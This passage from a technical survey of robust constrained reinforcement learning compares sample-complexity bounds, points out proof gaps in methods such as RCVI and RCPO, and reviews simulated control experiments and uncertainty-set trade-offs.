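The allowance in the third step keeps estimation error from making the best policy look infeasible. The grid increases computing time but not the number of samples, because the remaining budget doesn't affect the next state, so all budgets can share the same estimated rows. With the spacing $\varepsilon/H$ that Ganguly and Ghosh use, the grid has 2,000 points for $H=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$. With two cost limits, the algorithm needs all 4 million pairs of remaining budgets.

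The total variation bound comes from adding up errors. With $N$ samples per row, the error of one worst-case backup is of order $H/\sqrt N$, and over $H$ steps the errors add up to $H^2/\sqrt N$. Keeping this below $\varepsilon$ takes about $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ samples per row. Each of the $H$ steps has its own $SA$ rows, so the total is of order $SAH^5/\varepsilon^2$. The bound of Clavier and colleagues is also about $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ per row, but their total has one fewer factor of $H$ because a discounted problem has the same rows at every step.

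The χ² bound has the same form. For KL balls, the number of samples also grows as $1/(\rho^2p_{\min}^2)$, where $p_{\min}$ is the smallest positive transition probability in the nominal model. The table ignores constants and logarithms, and its example column uses 10 states, 2 actions, $H=10$, $\varepsilon=0.1$, $\zeta=1$, and, for KL, $\rho=0.021$ and $p_{\min}=0.05$:

| Problem and result | Samples | Example | Cost overrun |
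|---|---|---|---|
| CMDP, Vaswani and colleagues | $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ | 2 million | At most ε |
| CMDP, Vaswani and colleagues | $SAH^5/(\zeta^2\varepsilon^2)$ | 200 million | None |
| Robust MDP, Clavier and colleagues | $SAH^4/\varepsilon^2$ | 20 million | No budget |
| Robust MDP with a small set, Clavier and colleagues | $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ | 2 million | No budget |
| RCMDP, Ghosh (2024), with a solver assumed | Order $1/\varepsilon^2$ | | At most ε |
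| RCMDP, RCVI, total variation or χ² | $SAH^5/\varepsilon^2$ | 200 million | At most ε (claimed) |
| RCMDP, RCVI, KL | $SAH^4/(\rho^2p_{\min}^2\varepsilon^2)$ | 18 trillion | At most ε (claimed) |

The KL theorem has a factor of $S^2A^2$, but the discussion after it has $SA$. The proof bounds the error one row at a time, which supports $SA$, though with $H^5$ if each step has its own rows. The bound also can't be tight for small uncertainty sets, because it grows without limit as the radius shrinks to 0, where the problem becomes an ordinary CMDP.

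According to Ganguly and Ghosh, Ghosh's 2024 workshop paper relies on an oracle, a routine that solves the policy optimisation problem on request. They call access to such an oracle generally impractical, and when there are several cost limits, the hardness results imply that no efficient oracle exists unless P = NP.

The allowed overrun $\varepsilon$ should be judged relative to the budget. For the machine with a budget of 0.25, $\varepsilon=0.1$ would allow a cost 40% over the limit. Reducing the overrun to 10% takes 16 times as many samples. A designer who wants no overrun can train with a budget of $b-\varepsilon$, but the theorem then compares the reward only with that of the best policy for the smaller budget. It doesn't bound the reward lost by tightening the budget. In the single-model problem, the factor $1/\zeta^2$ accounts for that loss.

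### A gap in RCVI's proof

The third step of RCVI requires every combination of state and remaining budget to stay within that budget. The original problem limits only the average cost over all runs, so low-cost runs can offset high-cost ones. Ganguly and Ghosh incorrectly treat the two requirements as equivalent.

Suppose a robot finds a bridge open or closed, each with nominal probability 0.5, and the total variation radius is 0.05. A closed bridge forces a detour with a cost of 1. If the bridge is open, the robot can hurry across, with a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, or cross slowly, with no reward or cost. The budget is 0.6. A robot that always crosses slowly has a worst-case cost of 0.55, so the problem is feasible. When the bridge is open, RCVI has a remaining budget of 0.6, so it hurries with probability 0.6. When the bridge is closed, no action meets the condition, so it stops trying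 to reduce cost. The worst-case cost is $0.55+0.45\times0.6=0.82$, which exceeds the budget. More samples don't help, because the error is in the rule and would remain even if the algorithm knew the nominal probabilities exactly.

The rule can also be too strict. If the detour has zero cost and the budget is 0.5, the robot could hurry across an open bridge 91% of the time and stay within the budget. RCVI allows only 50%, which reduces the worst-case reward from 0.41 to 0.23.

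So neither half of the theorem holds for the algorithm as printed. Fixing it would require letting the algorithm divide the expected budget unevenly among the possible next states. The error calculation for a fixed policy doesn't depend on the faulty step, so with about $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ samples per row, a designer can still estimate a finished policy's worst-case cost to within about $\varepsilon$ when the uncertainty sets are total variation balls.

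The corrected proofs from the previous section affect only RCVI's comparison with earlier methods. Ganguly and Ghosh estimate that two of these, EpiRC-PGS and RNPG, need at least $1/\varepsilon^8$ samples, because each of about $1/\varepsilon^4$ updates needs a robust evaluation. The number of updates for EpiRC-PGS depended on subgradient dominance, which Kitamura and colleagues refuted. The number for RNPG comes from Ganguly and colleagues, who count iterations rather than samples. The $1/\varepsilon^8$ estimate also assumes that a designer draws new samples for every update, although one good estimate of the rows can serve all of them.

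RCVI's tests provide little evidence about samples either, because an iteration can use any number of them. On the six-state river problem, RCVI reached the same reward as RNPG and a robust version of CRPO in about 50 iterations, while the other two needed nearly 500 just to meet the cost limit. On a random problem with 10 states and 5 actions, it was at least 15 times as fast, though it occasionally exceeded the limit during training. The listed settings are 1,000 samples per row and runs of 1,000 steps. For runs of that length, the theory requires about $10^{12}/\varepsilon^2$ samples per row.

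### Learning against an opponent

Online, Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh (2026), in *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees*, replace the ball around a nominal model with an opponent who acts. The next state is

$$s_{h+1}=f(s_h,a_h,\bar a_h)+\text{noise},$$

where $\bar a_h$ is the opponent's action and the agent doesn't know $f$. Their example is a car merging into a busy lane, where another driver may speed up to close the gap. They argue that fixed uncertainty sets can't represent opponents who react to the agent's policy. But the worst-case model in an ordinary robust problem also depends on the policy. What is new here is that the opponent acts through a defined channel, such as a car's accelerator, and that the agent has to learn the dynamics from experience.

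Their algorithm, RHC-UCRL, keeps a prediction of the next state and a measure of its uncertainty. Every model within a multiple of that uncertainty counts as plausible. In each run, the algorithm does the following:

1. Choose the agent's policy, assuming the most favourable plausible dynamics and the most harmful opponent.
2. Choose the opponent's policy that does the most harm to this agent, assuming the least favourable plausible dynamics.
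3. Run both policies in the environment and refit the model to the data.

Suppose the car predicts that a merge leaves a gap of 10 metres, give or take 3, and the other driver can reduce it by 4. The agent optimistically evaluates the merge at $13-4=9$ metres, and the opponent evaluates it at $7-4=3$. This optimism makes the agent try manoeuvres it is unsure about, which is how it learns, but some of them will break the limit. As data accumulates, the uncertainty shrinks and the two evaluations approach each other. The regret in each run is at most a multiple of the difference between them.

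Both policies are scored by reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost overrun, with no bonus for unused budget. The best feasible policy scores at least 0, and rewards total at most about $H$, so an agent that maximises the score can't expect an overrun above $H/\lambda$. A large $\lambda$ keeps this bound small, but it also multiplies the effect of model errors on the regret.

Ganguly and colleagues set $\lambda=T^\kappa$ for $T$ runs, with $\kappa$ between 0 and 1/2, and state both bounds in terms of $\sqrt{T\Gamma_T}$, where $\Gamma_T$ measures how hard the dynamics are to learn. But both bounds also depend on $T$ through $\lambda$. The regret bound contains $\lambda$, so it grows as $T^{1/2+\kappa}$. The violation bound contains a factor $1+\alpha$, where $\alpha$ includes the $H/\lambda$ overrun per run, which adds a term of order $T^{1-\kappa}$. The best balance is $\kappa=1/4$, where both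 grow as $T^{3/4}$ if $\Gamma_T$ and the width of the plausible set barely grow. Halving the average violation then takes 16 times as many runs, compared with 4 times if the total violation grew as $\sqrt T$.

Both bounds depend more strongly on the length of a run, $H$, because they contain the factor $C^H$. Here $C$ combines constants that measure how steeply the dynamics, the uncertainty and the policies change with the state. If all of these constants are 1, $C$ is about 6.9, and $C^{10}$ is about 250 million. The unconstrained method that RHC-UCRL extends has the same exponential factor.

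For comparison, *Towards Achieving Sub-linear Regret and Hard Constraint Violation in Model-free RL* (Ghosh, Zhou and Shroff, 2024) studies online learning with a cost limit and no opponent. Its regret and total violation are both of order $\sqrt{d^3H^4K}$ for $K$ runs and $d$ features, where runs under the limit do not offset runs over it in the violation total. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* also covers the single-model case. When small overruns are acceptable, its algorithm plans with a slightly larger budget, $b+\tau$, for the same reason that RCVI has an allowance.

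Another limitation of RHC-UCRL's violation bound is that it measures the overrun against the opponent the algorithm chose, which may not be the worst one. The penalty limits the difference, because an opponent that passed up more than $H/\lambda$ of available overrun would score worse on its own objective. The true worst-case overrun therefore exceeds the measured one by at most $H/\lambda$ plus the model error.

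The theorem also assumes that the algorithm solves both optimisation problems exactly. Ganguly and colleagues call these problems hard to solve directly and use neural networks in their tests, with $\lambda$ chosen by hand. On CartPole, with a cost threshold of 30, RHC-UCRL stayed under the threshold and earned a reward close to 500 after about 4,000 runs. A version without a cost limit exceeded the threshold from about run 1,000 onwards and earned slightly less. On a pendulum task, the version without a limit earned more than RHC-UCRL but stayed over the threshold. Beating a method that ignores cost shows that the penalty works, but it gives little evidence about the effect of the optimism.

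### States that the nominal model rarely visits

A robust guarantee depends on states that matter under the worst model but may be rare under the nominal one. Suppose an action leads to a failure state with nominal probability 0.001. With a total variation radius of 0.05, the worst-case probability is 0.051. If the estimated future cost of the failure state is wrong by 1, the action's expected cost is wrong by 0.001 under the nominal model and by 0.051 under the worst one.

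An agent that learns by acting in the nominal environment has to take this action 2,995 times to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure state at least once. Estimating a recovery rate near one half to within about 0.1 takes 100 visits to that state, which means about 100,000 attempts. Under the worst model, about 2,000 attempts would be enough. With a simulator that can start in any state, the designer can start in the failure state and needs only 100 queries.

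RHC-UCRL avoids much of this problem because the opponent's policy pushes the system towards the harmful states while the agent is learning. This only works if the designer can control the opponent during training. In the merging example, the designer would have to simulate the other driver or hire one.

If the failure state never appears in the data, the designer has to use the upper bound on its future cost, which is 10 over ten steps that each cost at most 1. With a total variation radius of 0.05, this bound adds 0.5 to the worst-case cost of every action that the uncertainty ball covers. If the designer knew that the true future cost was 1, the increase would be 0.05.

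A KL ball has the support problem instead. With 1,000 samples, there is a 37% chance that an outcome of probability 0.001 never appears in the data, in which case every distribution in the ball gives it probability zero. This is one reason for the factor $1/p_{\min}^2$ in RCVI's KL bound. At $p_{\min}=0.001$ the factor is a million, although Ganguly and Ghosh don't prove that any method needs that many samples.

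### Fixed datasets

Coverage is even harder with offline data, because the policy that produced the records determines what they contain. If careful operators chose the risky action in only one step out of ten, collecting 2,995 attempts at it would take about 30,000 logged steps.

Recent work has solved parts of the offline problem separately. *DR-SAC* (2025) trains a robust controller from a fixed dataset for tasks with continuous actions. It fits a generative model to the data to approximate the nominal transitions. Its reported reward in perturbed environments is up to 9.8 times that of SAC, a standard method, but it has no cost limit. *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization* (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) includes a cost limit but no uncertainty set. It first trains a diffusion model, a type of generative neural network, to imitate the policy that produced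 the data. It then extracts a simpler policy from that model while adjusting the gradients to balance reward against safety. In the reported experiments, the method consistently met its cost limits on robot learning tasks.

Adding a cost limit to one or an uncertainty ball to the other would not be enough to combine the two. Under the best feasible policy, the worst model for reward and the worst model for cost can send the system to different states, and the dataset would have to cover both sets. A log of safe operation is likely to have the least data on the states the system visits most under the worst model for cost.

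## Tests in simulated control under changed dynamics

Checking a finished policy with the robust Bellman equation requires a table of nominal transition probabilities. A walking robot has no such table because its joint angles and speeds can take infinitely many values. Deep reinforcement learning instead trains a neural network, called a critic, to estimate the future reward or cost from any state and action. Designers can't compute the worst-case cost exactly in this setting, so they estimate it during training and then run the finished policy in simulators with changed physics. These tests can reveal a violation of the cost limit, but they can't rule one out in untested models.

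### Estimating a worst case with a neural network

An ordinary cost critic learns from single transitions. When an agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, incurs cost $c$ and arrives in $s'$, the critic moves its estimate for $(s,a)$ towards $c+\gamma Q(s',a')$, where $Q$ is its current estimate and $a'$ is the policy's next action. A robust critic needs the highest expected value of $Q(s',a')$ that the uncertainty set allows.

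The simplest approximation runs several simulators from the same state. Suppose the normal simulator takes a robot to a state with an estimated future cost of 4.0. A simulator with a heavier body leads to an estimate of 4.6, and one with a longer leg leads to 5.2. With $\gamma=0.99$ and no immediate cost, the ordinary critic moves towards 3.96 and the robust one towards 5.15.

A designer can instead train an adversary, a second neural network that learns to raise the agent's cost. Some adversaries choose the transition probabilities, and others occasionally take over the agent's controls. The last option is to add a penalty to the ordinary target. For a Wasserstein ball, the penalty is the radius times the steepness of the future cost. The designer can estimate this steepness from the critic without another simulator.

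None of these methods certifies the whole uncertainty set. A list of simulators leaves out the models between and beyond its entries, and the worst case need not be at an extreme. For example, a pole of intermediate length might swing in time with the controller's corrections and be harder to steady than a long or short one. An adversary network may miss the worst model. If it finds a model with a cost of 0.20 and the budget is 0.25, the designer learns only that the worst-case cost is at least 0.20, but showing that the limit holds requires an upper bound. A penalty depends on the steepness of the critic's estimate, which may be flat at a cliff edge if the critic has no training data from the far side.

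The critic also introduces errors. The convergence proof for the robust Bellman equation doesn't cover neural networks, and if all the training runs come from the normal simulator, the critic must extrapolate to estimate the future cost of states that only altered dynamics would reach. Taking a maximum over noisy estimates also biases the result upwards. If the estimates for three equally costly next states have independent Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 1, the largest is 0.85 too high on average. This makes the policy more cautious for a reason unrelated to the uncertainty set.

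### The first systematic test

In 2020, Mankowitz and colleagues believed that nobody had yet studied how changed dynamics affect an agent's ability to stay within its cost limits. They used the Real-World RL suite, a set of control tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator with built-in safety limits and adjustable physics. They trained a non-robust agent on ten tasks, and it learned to stay within the limits under normal physics. They then froze its policy and changed one physical quantity at a time. As the quantity moved further from its normal value, the agent earned less reward and exceeded its limit by more.

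The main comparison used six tasks. In the cartpole tasks, a cart swings a pole upright, and the pole has to move slowly near the top. A two-legged walker has a limit on joint speed, and a four-legged robot has a limit on joint angles. The average cost per step may be at most 0.115 for the cartpole, 0.1 for the walker and 0.7 for the four-legged robot. If each unsafe step costs 1, the walker may move a joint too fast in one step out of ten. The four-legged robot's limit seems very loose by comparison.

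Each robust agent trained with the normal physics and two altered versions. It always acted in the normal simulator, and at every step the altered simulators computed where the same action would have led. The researchers then tested it on values that had not appeared in training:

| Robot and changed quantity | Normal value | Values in training | Range of test values | Tests outside the training range |
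|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole, joint damping | 0 | 0, 0.005, 0.01 | 0.0025 to 0.035 | 5 of 9 |
| Cartpole, slider damping | 0.001 | 0.001, 1.7, 1.9 | 1.0 to 2.6 | 5 of 9 |
| Cartpole, pole mass | 0.1 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 | 0.05 to 0.8 | 5 of 9 |
| Four-legged robot, shin length | 0.25 | 0.25, 0.625, 0.70 | 0.85 to 1.2 | 10 of 10 |
| Walker, thigh length | 0.225 | 0.17, 0.20, 0.225 | 0.148 to 0.21 | 5 of 9 |
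| Walker, torso length | 0.3 | 0.3, 0.32, 0.34 | 0.42 to 0.57 | 9 of 9 |

Of the 55 test values, 39 lay outside the range covered in training, and the longest shin was almost five times its normal length. Results outside the uncertainty set neither confirm nor contradict the theory, so the test mostly measured how well robust training works when its assumptions don't hold.

The study reports three measures. The return is the total reward over a run of 1,000 steps, with a maximum of 1,000. The overshoot is the amount by which the average cost per step exceeds the limit, counted as zero when the agent is within the limit. The penalised return subtracts 1,000 times the overshoot from the return. The researchers added robustness to two existing algorithms, D4PG and DMPO, and averaged the results over five training runs with different random seeds. These are the averages over all tasks and test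 values:

| Agent | Return, D4PG | Overshoot, D4PG | Penalised return, D4PG | Return, DMPO | Overshoot, DMPO | Penalised return, DMPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost limit, not robust | 673 | 0.18 | 491 | 599 | 0.19 | 411 |
| Robust in reward only | 708 | 0.17 | 542 | 686 | 0.19 | 500 |
| Robust in cost only | 684 | 0.11 | 579 | 674 | 0.12 | 556 |
| Robust in both | 734 | 0.10 | 635 | 752 | 0.10 | 653 |
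| Robust in cost, mean reward | 723 | 0.12 | 601 | not run | not run | not run |

The agent robust in both reward and cost had the highest return and the lowest overshoot with both algorithms, so it ranks first at any penalty weight. Other rankings depend on the weight. With D4PG, the agent robust only in cost beats the agent robust only in reward at a weight of 1,000, but it would lose at any weight below about 390.

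Robust training cut the overshoot by a little under half. For the walker's limit of 0.1, an overshoot of 0.18 would mean unsafe joint speeds in 28% of steps, and an overshoot of 0.10 would still mean 20%, twice the limit. Making only the reward robust barely changed the overshoot, which supports treating the cost limit separately.

The reward gain is less certain for D4PG than for DMPO. The fully robust agent beat the non-robust agent by 61 points with D4PG and by 154 with DMPO, while the reported spreads around the returns range from 57 to 93 points. The version that averages reward over the training simulators did almost as well as the fully robust agent, but it tended to do worse when the physics changed a lot.

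On the walker with altered thighs, the two DMPO agents with robust cost limits stayed within the limit in both the normal simulator and a test simulator. Their cost was so far below the limit that Mankowitz and colleagues suspected the agents were too cautious. The agents' Lagrange multipliers also stayed above zero, even though the agents met the limit under normal physics. This happened because the multiplier responds to the critic's worst-case estimate, and the critic's estimates for the altered simulators were still over the limit. The agents never completed a run in an altered simulator during training, so training gave no direct check on those estimates.

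### Small steps with a bound on each one

The method of Mankowitz and colleagues gives no assurance about any single policy update. Sun and colleagues tried to provide one in 2024 by extending trust-region methods, which let a policy change only slightly per update because data from the current policy describes only similar policies well. Their algorithm, robust constrained policy optimization (RCPO), does the following in each round:

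1. Search for the worst model for the current policy's reward, by gradient descent on the transition probabilities.
2. Change the policy to raise reward under that model, keeping the average KL divergence from the current policy at most $\delta$.
3. Search for the worst model for the current policy's cost.
4. If the predicted cost of the new policy under that model is over budget, replace the policy with the nearest one whose predicted cost is within it.

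RCPO builds on constrained policy optimization, a non-robust method that raises reward and enforces the cost limit in a single step. That step can have no solution when the current policy already exceeds the limit, so RCPO does these in separate steps.

With too many states for a table, the search for the worst model needs a compact description of the adversary's choices. One of the two that Sun and colleagues propose multiplies each nominal probability by an exponential factor and rescales:

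$$p(s')\;\propto\;p_0(s')\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{\eta^{\top}\phi(s')}{\lambda_{s,a}}\Big).$$

This has the same form as the worst row in a KL ball, with the future cost $V(s')$ replaced by a weighted sum of features $\phi(s')$. The adversary only has to learn the weights $\eta$ and the scales $\lambda_{s,a}$. The factor can't make an outcome possible if the nominal model rules it out, so the support problem remains. For continuous states, they propose a mixture of normal distributions.

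Suppose the current policy is feasible and the searches find worst-case values to within $\epsilon$. In cost terms, the theorem then bounds the worst-case cost of the next policy by

$$b+\epsilon+\frac{M}{1-\gamma}\Big(\frac{3\sqrt{A}}{(1-\gamma)^2}+\frac{2\gamma\epsilon_c}{1-\gamma}\Big)\sqrt{\frac{\delta}{2}}.$$

Here $A$ is the number of actions, $\epsilon_c$ measures how much the new policy's average action differs in cost from the old policy's, and $M$ is the largest ratio between the frequencies with which the policy visits a state under two models in the set. The bound shrinks slowly as $\delta$ decreases. With two actions, $\gamma=0.9$, $M=1$ (its smallest possible value) and $\epsilon_c=0$, a step of $\delta=0.01$ gives an allowance of 300, although no policy can cost more than 10. Reducing the allowance to 0.1 requires a $\delta$ of about one billionth.

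The matching statement about reward has a negative right-hand side, so it limits how much worst-case reward can fall in a step but doesn't prove that it ever rises. Sun and colleagues describe it as a guarantee of worst-case reward improvement, which is a stronger claim than the theorem proves.

As printed, the projection in the algorithm's fourth step omits the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ that turns an average per-step advantage into a change in total cost, though the paper's one-step version includes it. Without the factor, a policy with 0.1 of unused budget at $\gamma=0.9$ could raise its predicted cost by 1.0, so this step is worth checking before implementing the algorithm.

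The experiments are more encouraging than the bound. Three of them used small problems with KL balls and five runs per method. Their constraints require the agent to collect a minimum amount of a second signal, which is equivalent to a cost limit. In a gambling game with a 60% chance of heads, a radius of 0.1 lets the adversary lower that chance to about 38%. RCPO met the constraint throughout training, while a non-robust constrained method and a robust method without constraints violated it. RCPO's reward was close to the unconstrained method's. On a chain of 40 states, a radius of 0.15 lets the adversary raise the chance of slipping from 10% to about 30%. All three methods met the constraint, but the non-robust one settled on a worse policy. On a frozen lake with holes, only RCPO met the constraint.

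The only test with neural networks was Point Gather, a MuJoCo task in which an agent collects green apples and may pick up only a limited amount of red fruit. With random noise added to the environment, RCPO earned much more reward than two non-robust constrained methods and stayed within its limit. Sun and colleagues don't give the radius of the uncertainty set for this task, so it isn't clear whether the noise lay inside it. None of the comparisons includes another method that is both robust and constrained, so they can't show whether the trust region improves on perturbed simulators.

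### Perturbing the data instead of the simulator

Running altered simulators requires a simulator that the designer can alter and that is fast enough to run several times per step. Queeney and Benosman removed this requirement in 2023 by altering the recorded transitions. When the robot moves from $s$ to $s'$, their method creates five imaginary next states

$$s+(s'-s)(1+x),$$

where $x$ is a random number between −0.2 and 0.2, drawn separately for each coordinate of the state. A joint that turned by 10 degrees therefore turns by between 8 and 12 degrees in the copies. The average change is 10%.

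The critic estimates the future cost from each copy, sorts the five estimates from worst to best, and takes a weighted average using weights from the chosen risk measure. The main experiments use the Wang transform with parameter 0.75, which gives weights of 46%, 23%, 15%, 10% and 6%. For reward, the lowest estimate gets the largest weight.

As with the earlier fleet of good and poor machines, such an average equals the worst case an adversary could produce by reweighting the copies. Here the adversary can put at most 46% of the weight on any one copy, 69% on any two, 84% on any three and 94% on any four. The cost limit therefore applies to mixtures of the copies, not to each copy.

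The perturbation also leaves a coordinate unchanged in every copy if it doesn't change during the original step, because $s'-s$ is then zero. A joint that stays still in training therefore stays still in all the copies, even if wear might make it slip on the real robot.

Queeney and Benosman tested five tasks from the same suite as Mankowitz and colleagues, with a budget of 100 unsafe steps in a run of 1,000. Every method trained for a million steps with five random seeds and used the same underlying algorithm, CRPO, so the differences come from how each method handled uncertainty. The tests varied the cartpole's pole length between 0.75 and 1.25 times normal, the walker's torso length between 0.10 and 0.50 (normally 0.30), and the density of the four-legged robot's torso between half and one and a half times normal. In this table, "safe" is the share of policies and test environments in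 which the policy stayed within its budget, and reward and cost are relative to the non-robust method:

| Method | Safe | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost limit, not robust | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Perturbed data, plain average | 74% | 1.05 | 0.67 |
| Perturbed data, weighted towards the worst | 80% | 1.08 | 0.51 |
| Domain randomisation, same quantity as in the tests | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 |
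| Domain randomisation, different quantity | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Adversary that takes over 5% of actions | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 |

Most of the improvement came from simply including variation. Averaging over the five copies raised the safe share by 23 points, and weighting them towards the worst added another 6. The adversary did slightly better overall, mainly because of the four-legged robot, while the weighted critic was safer on the other three tasks. However, the adversary deliberately takes harmful actions during training, so it is only acceptable in simulation, while the perturbed-data method can also learn from a real machine.

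A robust limit requires safety in every test environment, and no method came close to that. A pole that is 25% longer doesn't correspond to any particular percentage change in the state, so when a policy fails at that length, nobody can tell whether the uncertainty set was too small or the critic's estimate was wrong.

### Domain randomisation against robust training

That table includes two versions of domain randomisation. One varied the same quantity as the tests, with training values drawn from the middle half of the test range. For example, it trained on pole lengths from 0.875 to 1.125 and was tested on lengths from 0.75 to 1.25. This version earned the highest reward of any method, and its share of safe results was only four points below the weighted critic's.

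The other version randomised the cartpole's pole mass and the friction between the robots' feet and the floor, while the tests changed pole length, torso length and torso density. It was barely safer than training without any variation. Domain randomisation therefore did well when the designer knew which quantity would change and gave almost no protection otherwise. The perturbed-data method didn't require this knowledge, although the evidence for its advantage comes from tests of only three physical quantities.

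This may explain why domain randomisation exceeded its cost limits when As and colleagues tested it on a real race car and a real four-legged robot. A real robot differs from its simulator in many ways at once, including some that nobody thought to randomise. The 55% result is probably a better guide to such cases than the 76% one. The studies by Mankowitz and colleagues, Sun and colleagues, and Queeney and Benosman used only simulation, as did the later CartPole tests of RNPG and RHC-UCRL.

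### A network that learns the worst dynamics

The algorithm of Russel and colleagues recomputes the worst-case transitions from scratch as training proceeds. Bossens (2023), in *Robust Lagrangian and Adversarial Policy Gradient for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, raises two practical objections. The agent faces the full worst case before it has learned anything, which may be too hard to learn from. Also, if the critic wrongly rates one state as the worst, the recomputed transitions from every state-action pair shift towards that state at once.

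He replaces the recomputation with an adversary network that outputs next-state probabilities. The network starts as a copy of the nominal model, which is estimated from runs with random actions, and changes gradually. Each update lowers the probability of the next states the network has just produced, in proportion to the agent's future reward minus weighted cost from those states, so the network drifts towards states that are bad for the agent. A separate multiplier penalises the network if its probabilities leave a ball around the nominal model's probabilities. The ball's radius is set from a 90% confidence level.

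Bossens computes the gradient of the penalty on randomly chosen state-action pairs. If he measured the adversary's deviation only along its own runs, the adversary could learn to steer towards states where it hardly deviates and still break the limit elsewhere. He reports that with random sampling the network stays within the ball in practice, which is a weaker assurance than a projection onto the ball would give.

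The adversary also searches for a single model that minimises reward minus the multiplier times cost, which can understate the worst-case cost, as in the earlier example of a machine receiving jobs. At a multiplier of 10, this objective has the same value whether few or many jobs arrive, so training can settle on the policy that accepts 75% of jobs and exceeds its budget by 50% in the worst case.

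Bossens compared six algorithms on an inventory problem and two navigation tasks on 5-by-5 grids, with 20 training runs each. The inventory tests changed the distribution of customer demand. The grid tests changed how often a move succeeded or where the agent ended up when the dynamics were disturbed. The score was the return minus 500 times the cost overrun.

The adversary network came first in the two tests on the first grid and second in the other three. On the inventory problem, it scored −3,059, compared with 32 for a version that used the same combined objective but recomputed the worst case directly. On the second grid, the best algorithm used the model that was worst for cost alone.

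On the first grid, when moves became less reliable, the algorithm that trained against the worst model for cost avoided the costly cells and broke no limit, but it never reached the goal and scored −200. An agent trained without robustness scored −134, and the adversary network scored −77. Bossens attributes the adversary network's better score to starting from the nominal model and making the dynamics harder step by step. On the second grid, where runs were shorter and the uncertainty set was tighter, starting from the worst case did not cause this problem.

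He also criticises Mankowitz and colleagues' approach because a few simulators cover few kinds of change, and building them requires knowing the simulator's internal parameters. His ball around each row covers far more models. But his network has to output a probability for every possible next state, which is feasible for a 25-cell grid but not for a robot's joint angles.

### Making the real system stay inside the set

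In all these methods, the designer chooses an uncertainty set and hopes that the real system belongs to it. Control engineering can help enforce this. *Distributionally Robust Planning with L1 Adaptive Control* (Hakobyan, Nazarians et al., 2026) combines a planner with a fast low-level controller that measures how the real system departs from the nominal model and compensates for the difference. The controller guarantees that the distribution of the real state stays within a known Wasserstein distance $\rho_x$ of the nominal one, so the planner only has to be safe for every distribution within that distance.

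The environment is also uncertain, for example when the robot must estimate obstacle positions from sensor readings. The method puts a second Wasserstein ball, of radius $\rho_z$, around the distribution estimated from those readings. The planner uses the combined radius $\rho_x+\rho_z$ and limits the collision probability to $\beta$ at each planning instant.

A limit of this kind also implies a limit on expected cost. If every unsafe time step costs 1, the expected discounted cost is at most $\beta/(1-\gamma)$, so $\beta=0.025$ keeps it within 0.25 at $\gamma=0.9$. Unlike a limit on the average over a run, this limit also prevents the planner from concentrating all the risk in a few time steps.

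The guarantee depends on strong assumptions about the system. The designer must know a linear model of the nominal dynamics, and the unknown forces must act through the same channels as the controls, as when a motor can counter an unexpected drag. These forces must also vary smoothly with the state. Obstacles must not react to the robot, which excludes the merging driver from the earlier example. The planner checks safety only at planning instants, though Hakobyan and colleagues note that a larger radius could cover the time in between. The evidence so far comes from numerical simulation, but the type of adaptive controller it uses has flown on a NASA test aircraft and a Learjet.

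## What robustness costs in reward, and how to choose the uncertainty set

A larger uncertainty set covers more models and leaves less reward. For the machine with a fast and a safe setting, the trade-off is a formula. If the fault rate on the fast setting can rise from 0.05 to $0.05+r$, the budget of 0.25 at $\gamma=0.9$ allows a total reward of $0.25/(0.05+r)$:

| Allowed rise $r$ | Share of fast steps | Reward | Cost if the rate stays at 0.05 |
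|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 42% | 4.2 | 0.21 |
| 0.05 | 25% | 2.5 | 0.125 |
| 0.20 | 10% | 1 | 0.05 |

If the fault rate never rises, the policy for $r=0.05$ leaves half of its budget unused. Raising $r$ from 0 to 0.05 lowers the reward by 2.5, while raising it further to 0.20 lowers the reward by only 1.5 more.

The policy can avoid faults on this machine because the safe setting never faults. Suppose instead that the safe setting faults with probability 0.01 and that the same rise $r$ applies to it. Always running safe then has a worst-case cost of $10\,(0.01+r)$, so no policy is feasible once $r$ exceeds 0.015. Below that point, the best reward is $3.75-250r$, and a rise of only 0.005 reduces it by a third. The reward lost to a given radius therefore depends on whether the policy can avoid the uncertain transitions. If it can't, a small radius can use up the whole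 cost budget.

### Cutting the budget instead

Instead of using an uncertainty set, a designer could bound the difference in cost between the simulator and reality, then train on the nominal model with the budget reduced by that bound. For the machine, a per-step error of $r$ changes the total cost by at most $10r$, so the training budget is $0.25-10r$. With a fault-free safe setting, the reward is then $5-200r$. At $r=0.02$ the reward is 1, compared with 3.6 for the robust policy. At $r=0.025$ it is 0, compared with 3.3.

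The flat margin performs poorly because it allows for the error at every step, including safe steps that have none. If the safe setting is as uncertain as the fast one, the flat margin gives exactly the robust solution.

General transition errors use up the budget sooner. If the budget is one tenth of the largest possible cost, then by the exact form of the simulation lemma described earlier, an error of 0.012 per row uses up the whole budget at $\gamma=0.9$, and an error of only 0.0011 does at $\gamma=0.99$. Subtracting a general bound from the budget is therefore rarely practical for long horizons.

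SPiDR, a method by As and colleagues, instead puts the margin into the cost of each step. It adds a penalty wherever the simulator is unreliable, then solves an ordinary constrained problem. For the machine, a fast step then has cost $0.05+r$ and a safe one has cost 0, which again gives the robust policy. On a robot, nobody knows the simulator's error in each state, so SPiDR estimates it. At every training step, it sends the same state and action through several simulators with randomly drawn physics. The penalty is the summed variance of their predicted next states, multiplied by a constant.

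By the theorem, the policy is safe in the real system if the penalty is at least as large as the effect of the true error. Disagreement between simulators only approximates that error. If every simulator leaves out the same thing, such as play in a worn gearbox, their disagreement doesn't reflect it and the penalty is too small. As and colleagues also point out that an agent may avoid high-reward regions that are safe in reality but uncertain in simulation. On their two real robots, though, SPiDR earned at least as much reward as plain domain randomisation, so the loss can be small in practice.

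### Sets that let everything go wrong at once

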